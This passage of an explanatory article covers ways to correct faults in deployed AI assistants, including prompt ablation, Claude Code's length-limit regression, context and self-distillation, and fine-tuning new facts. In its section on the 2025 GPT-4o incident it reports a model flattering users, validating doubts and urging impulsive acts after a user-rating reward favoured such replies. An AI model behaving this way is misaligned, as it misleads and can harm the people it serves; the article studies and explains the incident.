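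Goblins did little harm, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, but a shop could spread a more harmful habit in the same way. If reviewers add apologies to replies about broken kettles, a reward model may learn to score apologies highly everywhere, and the assistant may start apologizing to people who ask about pan sizes. Pairs from other subjects in which the reply without an apology is better would teach the reward model not to favor apologies there. The shop also risks a feedback loop if it treats unedited replies as good examples. Few reviewers will bother to delete a harmless mannerism, so it enters the training data and becomes more common in the next model.

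### How a length limit made Claude Code worse

Changing a prompt can't make a model permanently forget anything, but a single line can lower quality in ways that seem unrelated to what the line says. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change with the new model on April 16.

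Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, which it eventually traced to the length limit and two earlier changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. The causes were hard to separate because each change had affected different users at different times. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the length limit on April 20, four days after its release.

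Removing one line at a time is a form of ablation. The developer scores the whole prompt, deletes a line, and scores the rest on the same tasks:

effect of a line = score with the whole prompt − score without that line

A negative result means the line does harm. Testing a 20-line prompt takes 21 versions, which is practical if a program or a model can score the outputs. The method can miss lines that work together. If two lines each make the assistant too brief, deleting one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic reported that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing every pair in a 20-line prompt would take another 190 versions, so it makes sense to test only pairs on the same subject.

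Small drops are also easy to miss, because random variation affects these scores just as it does in prompt optimization. Suppose a new line in the prompt lowers the share of tasks that an assistant completes from 70% to 67%. If the developer tests each prompt on a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, more than twice the real drop. The developer would need about 1,900 tasks per prompt to make the drop twice the standard error. Testing both prompts on the same tasks requires fewer, because only tasks whose result changes affect the difference. If the assistant completes 8% of the tasks only with the old prompt and 5% only with the new one, about 570 tasks are enough.

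Adding more evaluation tasks of the same kind won't reveal the problem if none of them tests the skill that got worse. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### What to test after each kind of fix

A regression test runs the same stored inputs before and after a change and compares the results. Besides the corrected conversations, the shop should include similar ones where the fix shouldn't apply, such as one about a refund the returns team has already approved. The choice of other tests depends on what else the method can change.

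| Method | Possible side effects | What to add to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on corrected text | Lost skills, copied errors, broad misbehaviour | Unrelated tasks and safety questions, at several points during training so that the developer can stop early |
| RLHF or DPO | The same, plus rewarded habits that spread | The tests for SFT, plus replies on subjects that the preferences didn't cover |
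| System prompt | Conflicts between lines, lower quality on other tasks | A broad sample of the product's own tasks, with and without the new line, on every model that uses the prompt |
| Guardrail | Wrongful blocking | Good replies that resemble the fault |

Training needs the widest tests because it can change any reply in any product that uses the new weights. A prompt needs tests on fewer kinds of tasks, but more often, because people edit prompts frequently and the same line affects each model differently.

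Fixed tests mostly find problems that someone expected, and OpenAI did not discover its model's increased use of "goblin" through a failed evaluation. A developer can also look for unexpected habits by having the old and new versions answer the same inputs, then listing the words whose frequency changed most. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 replies and becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did. In 10,000 replies from each version, it would appear in about 10 old replies and 27 or 28 new ones, a difference of nearly three standard errors. In 1,000 replies from each, it would appear in about one old reply and three new ones, which could easily be chance. Comparing thousands of words will always turn up some chance differences, so someone still has to read the replies that contain the words at the top of the list.

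## How fast a fix takes effect and how it is made permanent

Careful testing takes time, and users keep running into the fault until the fix is ready, so developers often make a quick fix first and a lasting one later. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it had to stop GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, from flattering people.

### The GPT-4o flattery incident

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an April 2025 update made ChatGPT praise people too much, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a milder example. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

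| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that employees called GG. |
| April | A small group of users tried a candidate called HH and liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. |
| April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday) | OpenAI released HH to everyone. |
| April 27 (Sunday) | Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. |
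| April 28 (Monday) | OpenAI began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours. |
| May 2 | OpenAI explained what had gone wrong and announced changes to its tests. |
| August 7 | OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. |

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects which replies score best. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

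For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66, if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, if they make up 40%.

The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial also looked good, but it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was likely to favor the same flattery. Expert testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI overruled them because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

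OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over a behavior problem even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to what expert testers notice.

### What the prompt change, the rollback and later training achieved

The prompt change was the fastest fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the leaked old prompt, which asked the model to "match the user's vibe", with the new one, which told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee first blamed the old wording, but the company later confirmed that it wasn't the cause. The new instruction could still help, because a developer can tell a model to stop doing something before finding out why it does it. OpenAI said the change reduced much of the harm but gave no figure.

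The rollback removed the faulty weights, along with any improvements from the update. It could only make ChatGPT as good as the restored version, GG, which had the same fault to a lesser degree. In a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

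Only new training could keep those gains and reduce the flattery in the model itself. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main non-reasoning version scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder.

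This fix arrived about 15 weeks after the faulty update. Training can be faster, and Cursor can release a retrained coding model every five hours. But Cursor already had a reward it could measure from users' actions, whereas OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when the problem began. The system card also says that prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact" than further training, so a prompt makes sense as the first fix but not the only one.

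### Temporary instructions in Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see when quick fixes are added and removed. In June 2025, the writer Drew Breunig compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The Claude 3.7 prompt had short instructions to correct particular faults, such as to count letters step by step and to avoid hackneyed images in poems. Breunig calls these instructions hot-fixes, and none of them remained in the Claude 4 prompt. Claude 4 still answered correctly when he asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry".

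Breunig inferred from the prompts and a test of an old fault that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the new model to behave this way. But a model that is better at following words and counting in general could also pass that test without targeted training.

The new prompt also added an instruction not to open replies by praising the user's question. Breunig thinks Anthropic added it because of the GPT-4o incident, which had happened too late for Claude 4's training. That is plausible, but the prompt includes no explanation.

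The 2026 prompts support his view only in part. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that a line discouraging the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was gone from the 4.7 prompt, presumably because the new model no longer overused them. But Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same line in the September prompt for Fable 5.1, a model from a different Claude family, although the Fable 5 prompt hadn't contained it. Even if training fixed the habit in Opus, the fix evidently didn't carry over to every later model.

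In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes the line that returned to the system prompt as another hot-fix. He suggests that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late.

An instruction can also disappear for other reasons:

| Instruction | What happened to it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that Donald Trump is president | Gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt | The model's training data now covered the inauguration |
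| Numbers of searches for easy and hard questions | Reduced to a general line about using as many as needed | Possibly that the newer model took the numbers too literally |
| A rule against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude | Gone from the Fable 5.1 prompt | Unknown |
| The word limits in Claude Code's prompt | Withdrawn after four days | Anthropic found that they lowered quality |

The reminder about the president is the clearest case of training replacing an instruction, and it involved a fact rather than a habit. A line missing from the published prompts may also still be in use, because those prompts are incomplete. Fable 5.1's replies to Willison described rules for ending abusive conversations that weren't in its published prompt. According to those replies, the rules came from separate blocks of instructions.

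A developer can check whether the new model still needs an old instruction by running an ablation, which means testing the model without it. If the fault doesn't return, the developer can delete the instruction. This test is worth running even when the instruction seems harmless. Breunig describes a user whose instructions for making presentations gave terrible results with Fable, and much better results after the user deleted a good part of them.

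### Moving an instruction into the weights

Developers can also move an instruction into the weights on purpose. But training the model on the text of an instruction, such as "Never promise a refund", makes it more likely to write that sentence, not necessarily to obey it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed a better way, context distillation. The developer trains a model without the instruction to behave as it would with it. The model plays two parts. The "teacher" receives the instruction and the "student" does not. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), they start with the same weights, so any difference between them comes from what they see. The basic version has three steps:

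1. The teacher receives the instruction c and a customer's message x, and writes a reply.
2. The developer removes c from the record.
3. The student trains to produce the reply from x alone.

This is SFT on text the model generated, much like ILF, which trains on revisions that a model generated in response to a comment. Reviewers don't have to correct each reply, so the shop can use thousands of ordinary customer messages.

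The basic version has the weakness of all SFT, which is that the student never practices recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student write the replies. At every token, the teacher calculates what it would have written next, given the same reply so far. Training lowers the average, over the student's replies, of

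L(θ) = (1/n) Σₜ KL(P_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_T(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where n is the number of tokens in the reply and P_T is the teacher. The two distributions differ only where the instruction matters. Suppose c is "The refund period is 30 days", and the student has written "You can request a refund within". The probabilities for the next token might be:

| Next token | Student before training | Teacher | Student after training |
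|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| "30" | 30% | 95% | 91% |
| Anything else (counted as one token) | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| KL divergence from the teacher | 1.82 | 0 | 0.02 |

At the next token, "days", both would give almost the same probabilities, so the loss would be close to zero. The unchanged words in a long reply therefore don't outweigh a small fix, as they can in ordinary SFT.

Ye and colleagues tested this with system prompts for medical questions and for recognizing harmful posts. The student model had no system prompt during the test.

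| Model and task | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Trained on the teacher's replies | Trained on the student's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful posts | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful posts | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
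| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful posts | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt in all six cases. It's odd for a student to do better than the teacher it imitates. The student's extra practice on similar questions may explain this, as Ye and colleagues suggest for their experiments on mathematics and games. With only 500 test questions, the smaller gaps between the last two columns could be due to chance.

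Training on the student's own replies also did less harm to its other abilities. After a small model learned the prompt for harmful posts, its accuracy on medical questions was about 4 points higher than with the basic version. The teacher's weights had to stay fixed. When they changed along with the student's, accuracy on one medical test was 50.0% instead of 56.8%, and success on a puzzle game was 18.8% instead of 53.9%.

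Putting earlier mathematics problems and the model's attempts directly into the prompt lowered accuracy on new problems from 75.1% to 70.5%. When the model first wrote general lessons from those attempts, accuracy rose to 77.4%, and distilling the lessons raised it to 79.7%. A shop with a store of old conversations should likewise distill general lessons from them, such as "the returns team decides on refunds", rather than the old replies themselves.

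### Using a correction as the added context

The teacher's extra context can be the correction itself rather than an instruction, so the model learns from each case without anyone writing a rule. Researchers call this self-distillation when the same model is both teacher and student.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows the teacher an example answer and asks it to respond in its own way. For the refund correction, the teacher would see the customer's message and the reviewer's reply, while the student would see only the message. The student then learns what the model would have written after reading the correction, rather than the reviewer's exact words.

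This should cause less forgetting, because the teacher stays closer to the original model. On a tool-use task, its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, versus 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the examples. The teacher still got every answer right, up from 42% without the examples.

In another test, the researchers taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its training. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. The 98% score is notable because the earlier experiments on fictional celebrities suggested that models often fail to draw conclusions from facts learned through fine-tuning.

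The method uses about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and takes roughly four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored lower with this method than with SFT, while one with 14 billion scored 7 points higher. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each reply during training mostly solved this.

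When a reviewer leaves only a comment, the teacher can read that instead. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model write an answer, add feedback f to the teacher's input, and recalculate the probability of each token in the original answer. The signal for a token is

log[P_θ(yₜ | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

If the comment "It's 30 days" lowers the probability of "60" from 0.6 to 0.02, the signal for "60" is log(0.02/0.6), or −3.4. If it raises the probability of "30" from 0.3 to 0.95, the signal for "30" is +1.2. The model learns which word was wrong and what to write instead, without anyone having to generate a revised reply.

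In the paper's example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Only a few tokens in the code received a strong negative signal. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method reached 48.8% with error messages as feedback, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which used only whether an answer passed.

Precise feedback seems to help most. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a correct solution or a critique of each step in the student's reasoning. The critique did 5.27 points better, apparently because it changed only the tokens where the reasoning had failed. A model may therefore learn more from a reviewer's comment on a specific sentence than from a perfect reply that shares little with the original.

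Ordinary users give this kind of feedback too. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the added context is the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint makes the extra words less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

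The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations in which users had often complained or asked for changes. Its scores rose slightly on every main test, including from 83.9% to 85.0% in following instructions. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations instead, the model still improved at following instructions, to 84.5%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding requests. The method therefore depends less on filtering than the DPO experiment by Jin and colleagues, although the two studies used different tests.

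The method could also repeat OpenAI's mistake, because users who enjoy flattery will ask for more of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to push a model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt. A shop, for example, could add one saying that customers can't change the refund policy.

It is unclear how much these methods teach a model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined two of them, including the one by Hübotter and colleagues, on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains didn't consistently extend to unseen problems, and most of them came from overfitting or from transferring reasoning habits the model already had. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that the training can also damage how models search for an answer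 when they reason at length. The methods could still teach a model a refund rule, which needs little reasoning, but these results mean that a developer should test the model on new customer messages rather than the ones used in training.

### What is gained and lost by leaving the prompt

A distilled instruction takes up no space in the prompt. This matters for long prompts. Claude 4's system prompt, for example, had about 23,000 tokens by Breunig's count, over 11% of the text the model could handle at once. Users also can't trick the model into revealing an instruction that isn't in its prompt.

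But nobody can read a rule once it is in the weights. Breunig could see that Anthropic had deleted its instructions about counting letters, but he had to guess what had replaced them. The only way to check such a rule is to test many replies.

A fix made by training is also harder to undo, as OpenAI's rollback showed, although more training can reverse it. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But retraining requires new feedback and another round of tests.

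Keeping an instruction in the prompt as a backup after distilling it into the model can make the model worse. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled instructions and hints into models and then put the same text back into the prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 setups, and models often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the text. This happens because distillation trains the model only on prompts without the instruction, so nothing controls how its behavior changes when the instruction is present.

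Their remedy adds a second term to the loss:

β × KL(P_θ(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x, c))

This penalizes the student for answering differently when the instruction is put back. For this penalty, training adjusts only the replies given with the instruction, so the penalty doesn't pull the other replies away from the teacher. It reduced the share of spoiled answers in 12 of the 14 setups, by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and adds one calculation to each training step.

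Wang and colleagues put back the original text, so they didn't test a changed instruction. If the shop distills "30 days" and later extends the period to 45, the new number in the prompt will conflict with the old one in the weights. It would be safer to distill only the rule against promising refunds and leave the number in the prompt.

Even a fix in the weights lasts only as long as the model is available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and a shop that rents a model has to switch when its provider retires it. The shop should therefore keep the original instruction and its test conversations. If the next model starts promising refunds again, the shop can put the instruction back into the prompt the same day.

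## How organizations choose a method for each type of fault

The right fix for the wrong answer "60 days" depends on whether the assistant had an old policy, had no policy, or misread the current one, so developers have to find the cause of a fault before they choose a method.

### Finding the cause

OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* compares fine-tuning to preparing for an exam through months of classes and repeated examples. Adding information to the input is like bringing the textbook and looking up the answer. OpenAI recommends adding information when the model lacks a fact, has an outdated one or needs private data. It recommends changing the model's behavior when the format is inconsistent, the tone is wrong or the model doesn't reliably follow the required reasoning.

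An example from OpenAI shows that a method that doesn't fit the fault can make results worse. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on correcting mistakes in Icelandic sentences and scored the results with BLEU. GPT-4 scored 62 with no examples, 70 with three examples in its prompt and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000. When OpenAI then had the fine-tuned model look up similar examples for each sentence, the score fell to 83. The model had already learned the task, so the extra text only distracted it. GPT-4 is an old model and the scores would be different today, but irrelevant text can still distract newer models.

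A developer who has stored the full input can find the cause by running it again with one thing changed at a time:

1. If the input didn't contain the fact the reply needed, add it. If the reply is now right, the system lacked a fact.
2. If no instruction covered the case, add one. If that works, the system lacked an instruction.
3. If the fact and the instruction were both there, remove everything else. If the reply is now right, another instruction or document was getting in the way.
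4. If the reply is still wrong, the model probably lacks the skill. If reviewers disagree about whether it is wrong, the fault is a matter of taste.

Each version needs several runs. If the model gets a reply right 60% of the time anyway, one good reply proves very little, but ten in a row would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time.

The table gives the method to try first for each type of fault. Its advice on particular kinds of training comes from OpenAI's *Model optimization*. The reasons and warning signs are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

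| What went wrong | First method | Basis for the first method | Reason (inferred) | Sign that another method is needed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system lacked a fact | Correct the documents or the search | Documented by OpenAI | Documents are easy to change | The right document was in the input and the reply is still wrong |
| It lacked an instruction | Add one to the system prompt | Documented by OpenAI | A prompt is quick to test and undo | The model follows the instruction only some of the time |
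| It ignored an instruction | Remove conflicts and merge overlapping lines | Inferred; OpenAI recommends SFT for this fault | Training can't settle which of two conflicting lines is right | Failures continue with a short, consistent prompt |
| It failed at a skill | Use ordinary program code or a stronger model | Inferred; OpenAI recommends reinforcement learning for complex reasoning | Code does arithmetic reliably | No program can do the task, and stronger models fail or cost too much |
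| It showed poor judgment or taste | Put sample replies in the prompt, then train on preferences | Samples inferred; OpenAI recommends DPO for tone and style | Good examples are easier to collect than rules | Reviewers disagree, so the organization has to settle its style before training |
| It broke a firm rule | Add a check outside the model, as well as an instruction | Inferred | Neither training nor a prompt can rule out a bad reply | The check flags too many good replies |

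### Why changing facts belong in documents

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a 2026 survey, describes retrieval as the default for companies whose models answer questions about company documents. It also notes that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. The alternative is to train the facts into the weights, but models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, and learning them can damage their existing knowledge.

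In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) demonstrated both problems with simple questions, such as where a town is. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

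The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When it trained only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best. When training continued until the model had learned all the unknown facts, that figure fell to 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fit the overall test accuracy well, in percent:

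accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Suppose half of the dataset is known and half unknown. Accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same effect in newer models with up to 8 billion weights (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). In their main experiment, accuracy on facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the new facts out. A KL penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

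The damage seems to come from confusion between similar names. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes instead of names, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. A shop that trains a model on new product details might therefore make it less accurate about products with similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related research in which newly learned answers became more likely in unrelated contexts. So a model that has just learned "30 days" for refunds might start to output the same figure for deliveries.

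Replacing an old fact may be even harder than adding a new one. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach five models, all now old, about recent news, invented people, revised medical guidelines and renamed programming functions. The OpenAI models could almost perfectly repeat the new facts they had trained on. But when the questions were reworded or required an inference, the five models averaged only 37% on new facts and 19% on updated ones. Google's two models learned almost nothing, which lowered both averages.

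Some evidence also favors training. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which happened after the models' original training. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% |
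| Further training on the articles | 32.0% |
| Retrieving passages from the articles | 65.4% |
| SFT on questions and answers about the articles | 81.3% |

SFT clearly performed best, so fine-tuning can teach facts. But the fine-tuned model had practiced on the facts in the test, because one AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same passages. To teach a model its returns policy this way, a shop would need to write many questions about the policy and retrain the model whenever it changed. Training on the policy document alone would probably help very little.

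Organizations can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI recommends that applications that retrieve documents include retrieved documents in their fine-tuning examples. The model then learns how to use a retrieved policy, and the policy can still change.

### What AI companies recommend

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to establish what a good answer is before they change anything. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* recommends starting with clear success criteria, a way to test against them and a first draft of the prompt. OpenAI suggests collecting at least 20 questions with correct answers and examining the failures before trying anything more complex than a prompt. For fine-tuning, it suggests starting with 50 or more good examples and adding more only if the remaining faults concern behavior rather than missing information.

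In 2025, Anthropic said that prompting is far faster than fine-tuning, and that switching models is sometimes an easier way to reduce cost or delay than rewriting the prompt. OpenAI gives more detail on training, perhaps because it offered more training methods. It recommends SFT for classification, fixed formats and failures to follow instructions, and DPO for tone and for choosing what to emphasize in a summary. It recommends reinforcement learning only for difficult specialist tasks, such as medical diagnosis, where experts agree on the right answer.

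OpenAI now sees less need for any of this training. In an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was more favorable in 2024, when it launched a fine-tuning service and promoted it as a way to improve accuracy, quality and consistency. Each company's advice fits what it sells, so a test on an organization's own corrections is better evidence for a developer than either company's advice.

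### Who can still fine-tune a hosted model

An organization that uses OpenAI's models may not be able to choose fine-tuning. OpenAI closed it to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027.

The fine-tuned models won't last long either, because each one shuts down with its base model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on January 14, 2027, so a company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on January 5 can use the result for nine days. OpenAI says it may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The other models on its fine-tuning list, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, were due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

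Anthropic's customers have had few options for fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for a single small model, which is now several generations old. At the time, Bedrock was the only fully managed service that could fine-tune any Claude model.

The main alternative is a model with downloadable weights, which an organization can train for as long as it likes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this much cheaper by leaving the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. This reduces the number of trained weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss of quality. The organization has to run the model itself or pay someone to host it.

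### Other constraints on the choice

The choice of method depends partly on how many corrections an organization has. A single correction is enough to fix a document or write an instruction. Fifty examples may be enough to try SFT on a consistent fault, but a reward model probably needs thousands of comparisons.

**Privacy.** Corrections often contain customers' names, addresses and orders. AWS trains a copy of the model that only the organization can use, which keeps the data away from other companies but not from the organization's own users. If a customer asks the organization to delete a conversation, it can remove the conversation from a store of examples, but removing its influence from the model's weights would probably mean retraining.

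Fine-tuning can lower running costs by shortening the prompt or allowing a smaller model to do the work. If training replaces 1,500 tokens of instructions, a shop that writes 100,000 replies a year saves 150 million input tokens. It should compare that saving with the cost of training, testing and hosting the model.

**Model replacement.** OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized versions, though it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Documents, test conversations and corrections carry over to the next model, and instructions mostly do, but fine-tuning has to start again.

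Some organizations need a regulator, a client or an internal committee to approve a changed model. The rules may treat a new prompt differently from new weights, so the developer should check them before choosing a method. Correcting a document will usually be the easiest change to get approved.

The organization also has to decide how reliable the system needs to be. In OpenAI's customer service example, each case the AI solves saves $20. A failure usually costs $40 because a person has to take over, but in 5% of failures the customer leaves, which costs $1,000. The average failure therefore costs 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $88, and the system breaks even when its accuracy is

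88 / (88 + 20) = 81.5%

Above that level, a fix is worth making only if it saves more than it costs. In OpenAI's example, a person decides cases where one failure would be very expensive, such as fraud, with the AI assisting.

### Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop

Airbnb built corrections into the daily work of its customer support staff. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system that retrieves Airbnb's policies and past cases and suggests two replies to a support agent, who decides what to send. The agents gave four kinds of feedback:

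| Feedback | What the agent recorded | What it helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which reply was better, and by how much | The model that writes replies |
| Adoption | Whether the agent used a reply, and why | The same model |
| Relevance | Whether each retrieved document was useful | The search model and the model that ranks its results |
| Missing knowledge | Information the agent needed that the system hadn't found | The same two models |

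Organizations can do much of the diagnosis from this feedback. If an agent rejects a reply and adds a missing policy, the fault was in the search. If the agent marks the documents as relevant but still rejects the reply, the fault was probably in the writing.

The trial involved 40 agents in the United States and more than 5,000 cases. Each agent gave feedback on about 11 cases a day. The median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, so feedback took each agent roughly an hour a day. Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that these agents were about as productive as their coworkers.

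Before training, Airbnb used a language model to filter out feedback that contradicted itself, such as when an agent preferred one reply but sent the other. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. Airbnb then trained the writing model with ORPO, a method related to DPO that combines the SFT loss with a preference loss and doesn't require a copy of the starting model.

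The researchers compared the resulting system with the original and with one trained on Airbnb's older kind of feedback, which staff entered in spreadsheets and a labeling tool outside live cases.

| Measure | Original system | Trained on older feedback | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
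| Helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The paper's main result, an 8.4% gain in helpfulness, is a relative increase from 0.658 to 0.713. Using the older feedback alone produced 60% of that gain. The test cases came from the live feedback, which may have favored the model trained on it. The clearest advantage of live feedback is speed, since updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

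AI models produced the helpfulness scores, which agreed with experts about 80% of the time. But people also preferred the new system's replies, by 60% to 33%. The rate at which agents used suggested replies rose by 4.5%, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting rate, so it is hard to tell how large that increase is.

The trial also shows why one kind of feedback may not be enough. When the writing model trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between its sources and people's fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Agents apparently liked some replies that cited the wrong documents. Keeping only examples in which the agent had also used the reply raised the overlap to 0.137, but helpfulness rose only to 0.718.

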